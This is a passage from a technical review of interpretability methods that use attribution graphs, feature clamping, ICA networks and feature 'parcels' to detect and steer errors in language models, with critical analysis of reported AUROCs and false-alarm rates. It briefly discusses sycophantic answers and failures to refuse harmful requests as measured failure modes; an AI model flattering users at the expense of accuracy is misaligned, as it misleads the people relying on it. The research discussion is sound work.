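Suppose feature P has activation 2 and output direction (1, 0), feature Q has activation 1 and output direction (0, 1), and a later feature T has input direction (3, −2). P contributes 2 × 3 = 6 to T and Q contributes 1 × (−2) = −2, so T's activation is 4. By the same calculation, an intervention that clamps Q to zero should raise T's activation to 6.

An attribution graph draws these influences as arrows. Its nodes are the tokens of the text, the active features and the candidate next tokens. Influence can also travel between token positions through attention heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) includes those routes by holding each head's attention weights fixed at the values they had on that text. The graph therefore accounts for the information a head moved, but not for why the head attended to those positions. That could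 matter for arithmetic, where a wrong step may begin with attention to the wrong pair of numbers.

Transcoders are also imperfect copies. Ameisen and colleagues used a more elaborate kind, whose features can write to several later layers. When they replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model with it, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases on a test that excluded easy tokens. To close the gap on a particular text, they add "error nodes" that supply whatever the transcoder missed. The graph then reproduces the model's output exactly, but part of the influence comes from nodes that nobody can interpret. Zhao and colleagues' graphs also contain error nodes, and they built them with the open library announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Zhao and colleagues report the training loss of their transcoders, but not how often the modified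 Llama picks the same next token as the original.

A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. CRV works backwards from the candidate next tokens and keeps the nodes and arrows that account for about 80% of the total influence on them. Different cut-offs leave different circuits. *CIRCUS* (2026) addresses this by pruning the same graph under many settings and keeping only the arrows that survive all of them, which adds 5.5% to the computation needed for the original graph. Zhao and colleagues used one setting, so it is unclear how much their results depend on it.

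### From graph to verdict

CRV reduces each pruned graph to a fixed list of global, node and connection statistics. The global statistics include the number of active features and the probability of the most likely next token. The node statistics describe how active and influential the features are and how they are spread over the layers. The connection statistics describe how the nodes are connected, such as the share of possible connections that are present or the length of the shortest path from a prompt token to the output. A gradient-boosted classifier, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, then estimates whether the step is wrong.

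Training it requires labelled steps. Zhao and colleagues had Llama evaluate random Boolean expressions (such as "True and not False") and arithmetic expressions, with 3 to 10 operators each, and solve word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. A larger Llama model judged every step. For the two synthetic sets, a program also checked whether the expression still had the right value after each step, and the team kept only the steps on which both methods agreed. The team also discarded everything after the first wrong step of a solution, because a later step can be valid arithmetic on a number that is already wrong.

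The table compares CRV with the best of the ten other methods tested, and separately with the better of two probes on the hidden state.

| Task | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, better hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.536 |
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.544 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.560 |

On arithmetic and grade-school maths, the best alternative to CRV was "energy", a single number computed from the model's raw token scores without any training. The hidden-state probes did worse and barely beat guessing. On two of the three tasks, they worked best on layer 0, which holds the token embeddings before any layer has processed them. Probes on the whole hidden state have done much better on reasoning in other work, so these probes were probably weak, and CRV's lead over them is little evidence that graphs beat probes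 in general.

The result also may not depend much on the graph itself. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the wiring statistics, the AUROC on arithmetic fell only from 0.925 to 0.909, compared with 0.883 when they dropped the node statistics. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from which features are active and how strongly, which a researcher could measure without tracing the connections between them (although some of the node statistics do use influence). The choice of classifier mattered less than one might expect. Plain logistic regression on the same statistics scored 0.764, 0.895 and 0.738 on the three tasks, beating the boosted trees on two.

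The classifier's accuracy may come partly from the length of the solution. The number of active features, one of the statistics that best separates right from wrong steps, grows with every token, since each token can activate up to 128 features in every layer. A classifier given that number can estimate how long the solution has become. If errors are more common at some points in a solution than at others, length alone would give it an advantage, as prompt length did in the code-correctness experiment described earlier. None of the ten comparison methods uses text length or step position, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

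There is also reason to doubt some of the grade-school labels. About 577 of the 8,737 steps are labeled wrong, and each solution can contribute only one because it is cut off after the first error. The model answered 75.8% of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set correctly, which leaves about 319 wrong answers. So at least 250 or so solutions with a supposedly wrong step still reached the right answer. Models do sometimes recover from a slip, but the judge probably also marked some harmless steps as errors. People who checked about 700 of the synthetic steps agreed with the judge 84% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned steps after a first error, which the final data leaves out. Noisy labels would lower any detector's score on GSM8K, including CRV's.

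### How many alarms would be false

Despite an AUROC of 0.925, the detector raises many false alarms when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong steps. At this 95% recall, Zhao and colleagues report that it flags 37% of correct steps on arithmetic, compared with 63% for the best alternative. On grade-school maths, it flags 80% of correct steps.

Those rates apply to correct steps, and nearly all steps are correct. Wrong steps make up 1.2% of the arithmetic data, so 10,000 steps would include about 120 wrong and 9,880 correct ones. The detector would catch 114 of the wrong steps and mistakenly flag 37.09% of the correct ones, or about 3,660. The same calculation is shown below for all three tasks.

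| Task | Wrong steps in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 20 | 19 | 7,900 | 99.8% |
| Arithmetic | 120 | 114 | 3,660 | 97% |
| Grade-school maths | 660 | 627 | 7,440 | 92% |

On grade-school maths, an operator who checked every step would find errors in 6.6% of them. Checking only the steps the detector flags would raise that to 7.8%, a gain that hardly justifies using the detector. The gain on arithmetic is larger, from 1.2% to 3.0%.

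The arithmetic data probably includes too few of the model's mistakes, so the true share of false alarms may be lower than 97%. Zhao and colleagues generated 40,000 arithmetic expressions, and the model's accuracy at each level of difficulty implies about 9,250 wrong final answers. Their data contains only about 1,900 wrong steps, so the filtering seems to have removed most of the errors. They acknowledge that requiring both labels to agree tends to drop ambiguous errors. Restoring the missing errors would raise the error rate to nearly 6%. Even if the detector caught them equally well, which is a generous assumption because they are the ambiguous ones, 87% of the alarms would still be false.

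A threshold that misses more errors could make a larger share of the alarms correct. For arithmetic, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages that share over all levels of recall, is 0.29, so at some threshold at least 29% of the alarms are correct. That might be good enough to decide which steps to check again. The area is only 0.14 for grade-school maths and below 0.01 for Boolean logic. The Boolean test data contain about 50 wrong steps, so small differences in those results mean little.

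### Errors that look different in each task

Like the neuron detectors for hallucination, the classifier has trouble with new material. Zhao and colleagues trained a version on each of three tasks and tested each version on all three.

| Trained on | AUROC on Boolean logic | AUROC on arithmetic | AUROC on grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
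| Grade-school maths | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best other method | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

A classifier trained on either synthetic task does better than guessing on the other, so the two tasks have something in common. But on GSM8K word problems, the arithmetic classifier scored 0.570, below the untrained energy score, even though the solutions are full of arithmetic. Many errors in word problems presumably come from misreading the question, and the classifier was trained only on bare expressions, which contain no errors of that kind.

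Training one classifier on all three sets brought performance on arithmetic and grade-school maths back to about the level of the specialised classifiers, but Boolean logic recovered only to 0.652. The combined classifier is useful if the operator knows in advance what kinds of problems the model will face and has labelled steps for each. A classifier with examples of all three kinds of error can learn a separate rule for each, so the result doesn't show that the errors have a common signature. It is unknown how well the classifier would do on a fourth task.

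### Too late and too expensive for early stopping

By default, CRV builds its graph at the last token of the step it is judging, so it detects a faulty step only after the model has written it. This could still save computation if the model is stopped before it builds further steps on the faulty one.

Zhao and colleagues also tried building the graph one step earlier, at the last token of the previous step (or of the question, for the first step). This makes the result a forecast, because the model has not yet written any of the step. The AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.860 on arithmetic and from 0.759 to 0.687 on Boolean logic, but barely changed on grade-school maths word problems, at 0.703 against 0.702. They say the later graph is better on nearly every measure, but it did better in only five of the nine comparisons in their results. For the word problems in particular, the signal that predicts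 an error seems to be present before the step begins, and may be something as simple as the problem's difficulty.

In either case, false alarms would be a serious problem for automatic stopping. With the default reading and a 37% false-alarm rate, a solution with five correct arithmetic steps would trigger no alarms only about 10% of the time, if alarms on different steps were independent.

CRV is also far too slow for early stopping. It requires training a transcoder for every layer, then building a separate graph for each step, with backward passes through the model. Zhao and colleagues say it takes orders of magnitude more computation than methods that read the output or the hidden state. They present CRV as a scientific instrument and say it is not meant for routine checking. Early stopping is meant to save computation, and a monitor can't do that if it uses more than the reasoning it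 interrupts.

### Lines of code

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to programs, with one graph for each line of code. It uses Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model with publicly available transcoders, on short programming tasks from the MBPP collection, in Python and in Java and C++ versions. GPT-4o labels each line right or wrong.

| Language | Wrong lines | AUROC, CodeCircuit | AUROC, best other method | False-alarm rate at 95% recall | Share of alarms that would be false |
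|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 18.4% | 0.799 | 0.514 | 78% | 78% |
| Java | 38.3% | 0.681 | 0.575 | 80% | 57% |
| C++ | 33.2% | 0.722 | 0.591 | 81% | 63% |

The last column is calculated from the error rates as before. Alarms look more trustworthy here mainly because the code contains so many errors. If every line of Python were flagged, 82% of the alarms would be false, and the detector lowers that figure by only about three points when it has to catch nearly every error.

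The labelling rule creates a problem that CRV's data avoids. Once a line violates the task, GPT-4o had to mark that line and every later line as wrong, even if a later line is fine in itself. Late lines are therefore wrong more often than early ones, and a classifier could score well by estimating a line's position in the program. The number of active features, which again differs between right and wrong lines, would help it do so. He and colleagues found that the AUROC on Python rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs grew to 30 lines, and they take this as a sign that the method copes well with complexity. The same rise would also be expected if the classifier relied heavily on line position. A baseline that uses only the line number would settle the question, but they did not include one. They also did not compare their method with a hidden-state probe.

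Transfer between languages was poor, given that the tasks were the same. A classifier trained on Java scored 0.554 on Python and 0.593 on C++, and one trained on Python scored 0.622 on Java and 0.571 on C++. He and colleagues call this robust generalisation and infer that code errors have universal signatures, because every transferred classifier beat a baseline that uses the probability of the model's most likely token, but that baseline performs close to chance. On C++, the best untrained method scored 0.591, about the same as the classifier trained on Java and better than the one trained on Python.

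### Clamping a feature to repair an answer

The advantage of a graph over an ordinary probe is that its nodes are specific features, which a researcher can try to change. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate this on the expression 7\*((5+9)+7). The model correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14. It should have added 7 next, but it multiplied 14 by 7 to get 98, then added 7 and answered 105.

CRV flagged the multiplication step, and the classifier's most important statistics showed an unusually high activation late in the network. Zhao and colleagues traced this to one feature in the last layer, number 91814, which is associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to the point of the error and clamped that feature to zero. This time the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21, then 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer.

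In a second example, the model evaluated −(5+(4\*9)). It reached 41, then treated the leading minus sign as "subtract 41 from −1" and got −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature just before that step, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and answered −41.

Zhao and colleagues take these repairs as evidence that the error signatures are part of what causes the errors. The first repair supports a narrower conclusion, that the model can finish the problem once it is steered away from the wrong word. The repair clamps a feature in the last layer, after which the model only converts the hidden state into token scores, so the clamp can only change which token the model writes next. The original and repaired steps diverge where "Multiply" becomes "Add". Lowering the score of "Multiply" directly might have produced the same correction without a transcoder or graph. The decision to multiply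 too early may have been made anywhere in the preceding layers.

The corrected solution later multiplies 7 by 21. Either the clamp was off by then or the model can multiply without that feature, and the paper doesn't specify which. The paper also doesn't compare this result with clamping other features.

The repair by He and colleagues is less open to the first objection because the feature they changed is in the middle layers. Gemma had written a binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, and updated the upper end of the range with `high = mid`. In that program, the search can get stuck on a single element and loop forever. He and colleagues interpret one feature as a "greedy matching" habit, and when they clamped it to zero, the model wrote the correct `high = mid - 1`. They also mention successful repairs by amplification but give no number.

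All of these are single demonstrations. Neither paper reports how many repairs the researchers attempted, how many failed, or how the same clamp affects problems the model already solves. That effect matters because CRV raises false alarms. If a system suppressed multiplication whenever CRV raised an alarm at the 95% setting, about 97% of the arithmetic steps it interfered with would have been correct, and some of those would need multiplication. In both papers, a person also examined the graph, interpreted the feature and chose the direction of the change. The classifier uses summary statistics and can't do any of this.

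### Interventions with a measured effect

Ameisen and colleagues offer better evidence that graphs can predict an intervention's effects, although their work explained correct answers rather than fixing wrong ones. In Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for 36 + 59 has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But reversing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same logic. They held attention fixed in these tests, so the results exclude any effect through attention.

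Two other groups have measured the effects of graph-inspired changes over whole sets of questions. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, studied questions that a model answers using retrieved documents. In the graphs of Llama 3 8B, correct answers had longer chains of influence and depended less on a few dominant tokens. A classifier trained on the graphs was on average 11.5 percentage points more accurate than the model itself at judging whether the model's answers were correct.

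Guo and colleagues tried to repair the reasoning by changing attention rather than individual features. They had noticed that wrong answers drew heavily on the documents before the model had processed the question properly. In the early layers, they therefore multiplied attention among the question's tokens by 1.5 and halved attention to the documents. In later layers, they strengthened the question's influence on the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions that mixed useful and distracting passages, a gain of about 34 correct answers. Unlike the clamping demonstrations, this experiment provides a success rate. But Guo and colleagues had identified the pattern on the same 667 questions, and they did not test whether other ways of reweighting attention would have worked as well. The same change applies to every question, so using it doesn't require building a graph.

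The most careful test of removing features comes from Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*. They compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with the maths model it was built from, using transcoders that learn only the difference between the two models' feed-forward blocks. They studied hesitation, when the model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. In one case, the model wrote "Wait" just after reaching the correct answer, 70. Hu and colleagues found no meaningful influence from the "70", although one might expect the graph to show the model checking its answer. The main contributors were features that directly promote hesitation words and features that respond to the fixed formatting of the prompt.

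They then removed all 5,623 features of these two kinds, 2.4% of the set, from the transcoders that stand in for the effects of reasoning training. The rate of "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens, and the average response shrank from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Removing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect, so the choice of features mattered. Accuracy held steady on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of hard competition problems.

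That intervention shortens answers but does not correct them, and it suppresses thousands of features, whereas Zhao and colleagues changed one. It also worked best in the model with the transcoders built in. When Hu and colleagues suppressed the same features at full strength in the original reasoning model, the output became incoherent. At half strength, the responses still became shorter, but accuracy fell slightly more.

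## Functional parcels borrowed from brain imaging

Clamping a single feature is precise, but a behaviour like inventing facts probably involves many features at once. Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brain scans, which record activity at thousands of points that mean little individually. They usually group points that are active together and treat each group as a unit. Several teams have tried this with language models, and Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They sort a small model's sparse features into 270 groups, called parcels, and use them both to detect failures and to steer. In one test, steering raised the share of harmful requests the model refused from 38.3% to 98.6%. However, they don't report testing whether the steered model still answers harmless requests, and their detector works only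 on finished answers.

### Independent component analysis

Functional brain imaging tracks blood oxygen at many points while a person does something. Researchers assume that the recording at each point is a weighted mixture of a few underlying signals, each produced by a network of regions working together. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to undo the mixing. In matrix form,

$$X = AS$$

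where $X$ holds the recordings (one row per point, one column per moment), $S$ holds the unknown signals, and $A$ holds the weight of each signal at each point. Only $X$ is known. ICA relies on the fact that a sum of independent signals usually looks more like a bell curve than the signals themselves do. It therefore searches for the combinations of recordings that look least like a bell curve.

In a language model, tokens take the place of moments. Suppose signal P is on at tokens 1 and 3, and signal Q at tokens 3 and 4. Unit A follows P with weight 2, unit B follows Q with weight 3, and unit C follows both with weight 2. Over four tokens, A's values are 2, 0, 2, 0, B's are 0, 0, 3, 3, and C's are 2, 0, 4, 2. From enough such recordings, ICA can recover the two signals and the weights, apart from their sign and scale. Keeping only the large weights gives two networks, A with C and B with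 C. A unit can belong to several networks, as C does here, which makes sense if units have several functions.

*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied ICA to three models. Its "neurons" are the entries of the vector that each feed-forward block adds to the hidden state, not the feed-forward neurons discussed so far. GPT-2 has 9,216 of these entries.

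Liu and colleagues first checked whether the same networks recur across text samples. They extracted ten template networks from a pool of news, encyclopedia, mathematics and code samples, then ran ICA separately on new samples and counted the networks that resembled a template. A match required only a Jaccard similarity above 0.2, a low threshold that two networks of 30 entries reach by sharing 11. GPT-2 produced 2,716 matches, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 produced 648, and the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM3 produced 19. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components per text are too few to recover them. They did not test this, and the simpler reading is that the networks are less stable in larger models.

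### Masking the networks

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 separately for each task. They then masked the entries belonging to ten networks, less than 2% of the total, and compared the damage with that from masking a random 15%.

| Task for GPT-2 | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, random 15% masked | Accuracy, ten networks masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
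| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 87.5% | 85.7% | 68.1% |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |

The chosen entries clearly matter more than random ones, but a few networks account for most of the lost accuracy. On AG News, masking one network of 36 entries cut accuracy to 57.5%, while masking another of 37 left it at 85.4%. For six of the ten networks, masking that network alone lowered accuracy by less than 2.5 points.

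It is also unclear what the important networks do. With its ten networks masked, Qwen2.5 scored exactly zero on five of seven tasks. Some of these tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would score far above zero, and the model had evidently stopped producing usable answers. A handful of entries in a transformer's hidden state often take far larger values than the rest, and removing them can break the model. ICA may simply be finding those entries. A control that masked other entries of similar size would help settle this, but Liu and colleagues' random control does not match for size, and they report it only for GPT-2.

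They also tried the reverse, keeping the entries in the networks and masking all the others. When they extracted 512 networks, the 1,606 entries in them (17% of the total) were enough for GPT-2 to score 86.1% on AG News, the same as the full model. They estimate that about 10% of entries is generally enough for acceptable performance. However, they left attention running normally and did not test random sets of the same size. These experiments identify parts that a model needs in order to work, which is of little help to someone who wants to remove one unwanted behavior without affecting others.

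### Sorting features into parcels

Sun and colleagues start from sparse features rather than neurons. They studied two base models, Gemma2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and one instruction-tuned model, Gemma2-9B-IT. From 5,683 research papers they compiled a list of 45 abilities, such as causal reasoning and verification, and the datasets used to test them. They ran question-and-answer pairs from these datasets through each model and recorded the average activation of every feature over each sentence of the answer. A feature's averages across thousands of sentences make up its response profile. They discarded features that were rarely active or that responded to almost everything.

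A clustering algorithm assigns each remaining feature to the parcel with the lowest cost. For feature $j$ in layer $\ell_j$ and parcel $p$, the cost is

$$J(j,p) = 1 - \cos(z_j, \mu_p) + 0.01 \sum_\ell r_{p,\ell}\,|\ell - \ell_j|$$

where $z_j$ is a compressed version of the feature's profile, $\mu_p$ is the parcel's average profile, and $r_{p,\ell}$ is the share of the parcel's features that lie in layer $\ell$. The cosine is 1 when the profiles have the same shape. The sum is the feature's average distance in layers from the parcel's members. A feature whose profile has a cosine of 0.8 with a parcel ten layers away costs 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so it would rather join a parcel in its own layer with a cosine of 0.75, which costs 0.25. Parcels can span several layers, but the penalty discourages it. Unlike an ICA network, a parcel shares no features with any other.

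The choice of 270 parcels is partly subjective. Sun and colleagues tried 10 to 300 parcels and scored each option. Clustering quality made up 40% of the score, and the other 60% reflected how specific and distinct the parcels' written descriptions were, which a language model largely judged. The same procedure gave 270 parcels for Gemma2-9B-IT and 240 for Llama.

The parcels look more stable than the H-neurons, but the reported tests differ. Across 16 settings of the clustering procedure, the average Jaccard similarity between parcels was 0.79, but these settings varied only the amount of compression and the number of iterations. The H-neuron selections were unstable when researchers resampled the questions or changed the random seed, and Sun and colleagues report neither check for the parcels.

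Other ways of grouping units may work almost as well. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's feed-forward neurons and a set of texts into matching modules, so that each module's neurons are especially active on its own texts. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a linear classifier using the average activity of 15 modules identified the type of task 82% of the time, compared with 79% using groups from K-means, a standard clustering method. Identifying which task a model is doing is also much easier than predicting whether it is about to fail, and Yu and colleagues did not test failure prediction.

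### Building a failure signature

To characterise a failure, Sun and colleagues compare good and bad responses in two ways. They average each parcel's activity over the tokens of the answer, then measure the coupling between each pair of parcels, meaning how closely their activities rise and fall together from token to token. The coupling is a correlation $r$, rescaled as

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

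which stretches out the values near 1 and −1. The failure signature is the average for good responses minus the average for bad ones, for every parcel and every pair. For example, the coupling between parcels named "Veracity-Check Module" and "Affirmation Detector" was 0.57 higher in truthful answers to TruthfulQA than in false ones. That is about the gap between a correlation of 0.5 and one of 0.8.

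Coupling is hard to measure in short answers. With only two tokens, any two parcels whose activity changes have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. This may explain why coupling differences reach 8.68 in the social bias results, which come from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. A difference that large requires an average $z$ of at least 4.34 in one group, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.999. Parcels are unlikely to be that closely coordinated, so the bias "circuits" that Sun and colleagues describe may be mostly a product of short answers.

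The detector condenses the signature into 12 numbers per response. Four add up the activity of the parcels and abilities that differ most between good and bad responses. Four measure how far the couplings depart from those of a typical good response, and four measure whether the whole response is more like the average good one or the average bad one. Logistic regression turns these numbers into a probability of failure. Sun and colleagues chose the parcels and couplings using only the training data, which avoids the common mistake of inflating detection scores by selecting features on the test data.

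### Two patterns of hallucination

The signatures of hallucination in Gemma2-2B differed between datasets. On TruthfulQA's misconception questions, truthful answers had more activity in parcels named "Binary Fact-Check" and "Outcome Detection", and false answers had more in "Country Identification" and "Celebrity Knowledge Retrieval". On NQ-Open's plain factual questions, truthful answers had more activity in "Country Identification", as well as in "Entity Recall" and other retrieval parcels. False answers had more activity in "Real-Name and Role Retrieval" and weaker coupling between some retrieval parcels.

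Sun and colleagues conclude that hallucination has at least two causes. On TruthfulQA, the model retrieves a tempting falsehood and fails to check it. On NQ-Open, it retrieves relevant facts but fails to combine them into the right answer. Whatever causes the reversal for "Country Identification", turning that parcel down might help with one kind of question and hurt with the other. The reversal is also consistent with the poor transfer of hallucination neurons between subjects.

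But the subject matter of the questions could produce the same patterns, because the good and bad responses in each comparison answer different questions. A parcel that responds to countries would be more active in correct answers to NQ-Open if Gemma answers geography questions well, and more active in wrong answers to TruthfulQA if many of its questions about countries invite wrong answers. Many TruthfulQA questions are also about what happens if someone does something, which could account for "Outcome Detection". Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would remove this problem.

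### Detection in finished answers

The detector's performance depends heavily on the kind of failure. Each score below is an average over several test sets. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

| Failure | Mean AUROC, Gemma2-2B | Mean AUROC, Gemma2-9B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.681 | 0.840 |
| Sycophancy | 0.666 | 0.657 |
| Failure to refuse a harmful request | 0.992 | 0.990 |
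| Social bias | 1.000 | 0.992 |

The scores are highest where the failure is visible in the finished text. Anyone can tell a refusal from a set of instructions without looking inside the model. In BBQ, the fair answer is usually that the text does not give enough information, so the detector may only have to recognise that option. An ordinary probe on the hidden state also scored almost perfectly here, at 0.999 and 0.991. Scores are much lower for hallucination and sycophancy, which are harder to detect because a false or flattering answer can look just like an honest one.

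For refusals, Sun and colleagues compared their detector with methods based on how predictable the text is, the model's first few token probabilities, and how much its responses change when the prompt is perturbed. None of these methods involves checking the text of the response for a refusal, which is the obvious alternative when the response already exists.

The hallucination detector beat all six alternatives, though sometimes narrowly. In Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.691 on NQ-Open, against 0.673 for SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers and checks them for contradictions. On TruthfulQA it scored 0.663, against 0.632 for a hidden-state probe. The detector had similar scores in the much smaller Gemma2-2B, so its better result in Gemma2-9B-IT is probably not due to size alone. Instruction tuning may have made that model's errors easier to detect. The evaluation did not include a comparison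 with random groups of features, although earlier work had found a good part of the hallucination signal in random neurons.

All these readings cover the whole answer. Sun and colleagues state that the detector classifies completed responses and is not for monitoring before generation. Nobody has shown that the signature is present in the first few tokens, where coupling would be especially hard to estimate.

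### Steering with six parcels

The steering doesn't need the detector to raise an alarm, because it applies the same change to every response. For each dataset, Sun and colleagues take up to three parcels that are significantly more active in good responses and up to three that are more active in bad ones. They boost the former and suppress the latter. A parcel with an activity difference of $\Delta_p$ gets the coefficient

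$$\alpha_p = 0.3 \tanh(\Delta_p / 80)$$

so that parcels with larger differences get a stronger push, up to a limit of 0.3. For "Binary Fact-Check", with a difference of 47.82 on TruthfulQA, the coefficient is 0.16. At full strength, the intervention then adds each of that parcel's features to the hidden state at 16% of its highest recorded activation. Sun and colleagues chose among four overall strengths on a validation set and measured the results on separate test questions. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

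| Measure | Test set | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | MedHallu (medical questions) | 78.6% | 84.7% |
| Correct answers | NQ-Open | 42.9% | 46.1% |
| Correct answers | TruthfulQA | 26.9% | 29.9% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | AdvBench | 72.4% | 79.8% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | JBB-Behaviors | 23.2% | 30.2% |
| Unbiased answers | BBQ, average of four topics | 65.4% | 66.9% |
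| Sycophantic answers (lower is better) | Factual questions | 26.4% | 25.3% |
| Sycophantic answers (lower is better) | Feedback on users' work | 64.4% | 61.9% |

The gains in factual accuracy are more encouraging than any result from suppressing H-neurons, and Sun and colleagues report gains on the same three test sets for both Gemma models. But TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so a three-point gain is at most about 25 answers. The experiment also lacked a control that steered random parcels, which matters because suppressing random neurons had raised MedGemma's accuracy. The six-point gain on medical questions is more convincing.

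The largest gains were in Gemma2-2B, where refusals on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, rose from 38.3% to 98.6%, and unbiased answers on BBQ rose from 58.3% to 84.5% on average. Gemma2-2B is a base model that has not been trained to refuse, so it had plenty of room to improve. In the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B-IT, which is closer to what people use, refusals were already near the maximum. Its BBQ average fell slightly, from 86.9% to 86.6%, and its score on questions about disability fell from 88.4% to 84.8%.

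A model that refused every request would score 100% on AdvBench, and one that always replied "the text doesn't say" would do very well on these BBQ questions. Ruling out such blanket responses would require testing the steered model on harmless requests that sound dangerous and on questions that the text does answer. Sun and colleagues report neither test, nor any test of general ability such as mathematics or fluency. The 98.6% is therefore good evidence that the intervention changes how the model responds to harmful requests, but it does not establish that the model has become better at telling them from harmless ones.

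It is also unclear how much the parcels contribute. The added term does not depend on the text, so at each layer the intervention just adds a constant vector to the hidden state. The "weddings" vector worked the same way and required only subtracting one prompt's activations from another's. Suppressing a parcel subtracts its features' directions even when those features are inactive, unlike clamping them to zero. Comparing this method with an ordinary steering vector built from the same good and bad responses would show whether sorting features into parcels improves the result.

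### What the parcel names are worth

A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, generated each parcel's name and description from the texts that most activate that parcel. Explanations based on the parcels depend heavily on these names. For example, "the model failed to fact-check" satisfactorily explains an error only if the parcel named "Binary Fact-Check" really checks facts.

Sun and colleagues tested the descriptions by using them to predict which parcels would be active on new data. The predictions correlated with actual activity at 0.21 in Gemma2-9B-IT and 0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.15 and 0.17 for the best alternative. The descriptions therefore contain some information about parcel activity, but not much, since a correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation.

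Sun and colleagues ran two other tests of what parcels do. In the first, they boosted a parcel and checked whether the output moved closer in meaning to the parcel's description. Where they tried several strengths, they kept the best score for each example, which favours a positive result. If boosting had no systematic effect and each of four strengths had an even chance of moving the output closer, at least one would do so 15 times out of 16. In the second test, suppressing the parcels linked to an ability reduced the likelihood of correct answers on relevant tasks more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. This is partly circular, because the links already took into account how much steering each parcel changed that likelihood. Half the weight in each link came from the similarity between the written descriptions of the parcel and the ability.

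The names also make it easy to pick out parcels that fit a preferred explanation. Sun and colleagues highlighted that "Self-Pride Recognition" was more active when Gemma2-2B gave sycophantic feedback, which they interpreted as sensitivity to the user's self-image. But the difference in activity was 2.57 for that parcel and 7.47 for "Mathematical Reasoning Core", which has no obvious connection with flattery. The users' work in this test included mathematical solutions as well as poems and arguments, so the mathematics parcel's activity may just reflect what the model was giving feedback on.

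### How far the brain analogy goes

Sun and colleagues caution that a parcel in a language model is a set of features with similar responses and has no location beyond its layers, unlike a parcel of the cortex, which is a continuous patch of tissue. They also warn that tasks with the same name may involve different processes in people and models. For example, a person has to remember a fact from earlier in a conversation, while a model can look it up in its input.

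The activity of Gemma2-2B's parcels on a set of stories predicted activity in language-related parts of the cortex when people listened to the same stories in a scanner. The correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.37 for the model's hidden states. This suggests that parcels are a good summary of what a story is about. It isn't evidence that they identify the causes of a model's errors, since none of the scans involved errors. The ICA results give even less support to the analogy with the brain. Finding "networks" in a model this way doesn't show that it is brain-like, because ICA returns as many components as the researcher requests from almost any data.

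### Matching parcels between models

If parcels were common to all models, a failure signature found in one model could be used in another. Sun and colleagues report that parcels are partly shared. They used GPT-OSS-20B as a judge to pair parcels from different models by the similarity of their descriptions, and found that activity was more strongly correlated between paired parcels than between random pairs. They also found that paired parcels tend to have similar functions, but this is nearly guaranteed because the pairs were chosen for their similar descriptions.

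ICA networks match well only between related models. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) extracted 64 networks from each model in a pair, gave both models the same texts, and correlated the networks' activity over time. It scored each pair of models by the highest correlation among all 4,096 pairs of networks. The score was 0.95 between Llama 2 7B and its chat version, and 0.54 between the 7- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Between the larger Qwen and models from other families, it was 0.17 to 0.38. It was also low, at 0.21, between Llama 2's chat version and OpenLLaMA, which has the same architecture but was trained on different data.

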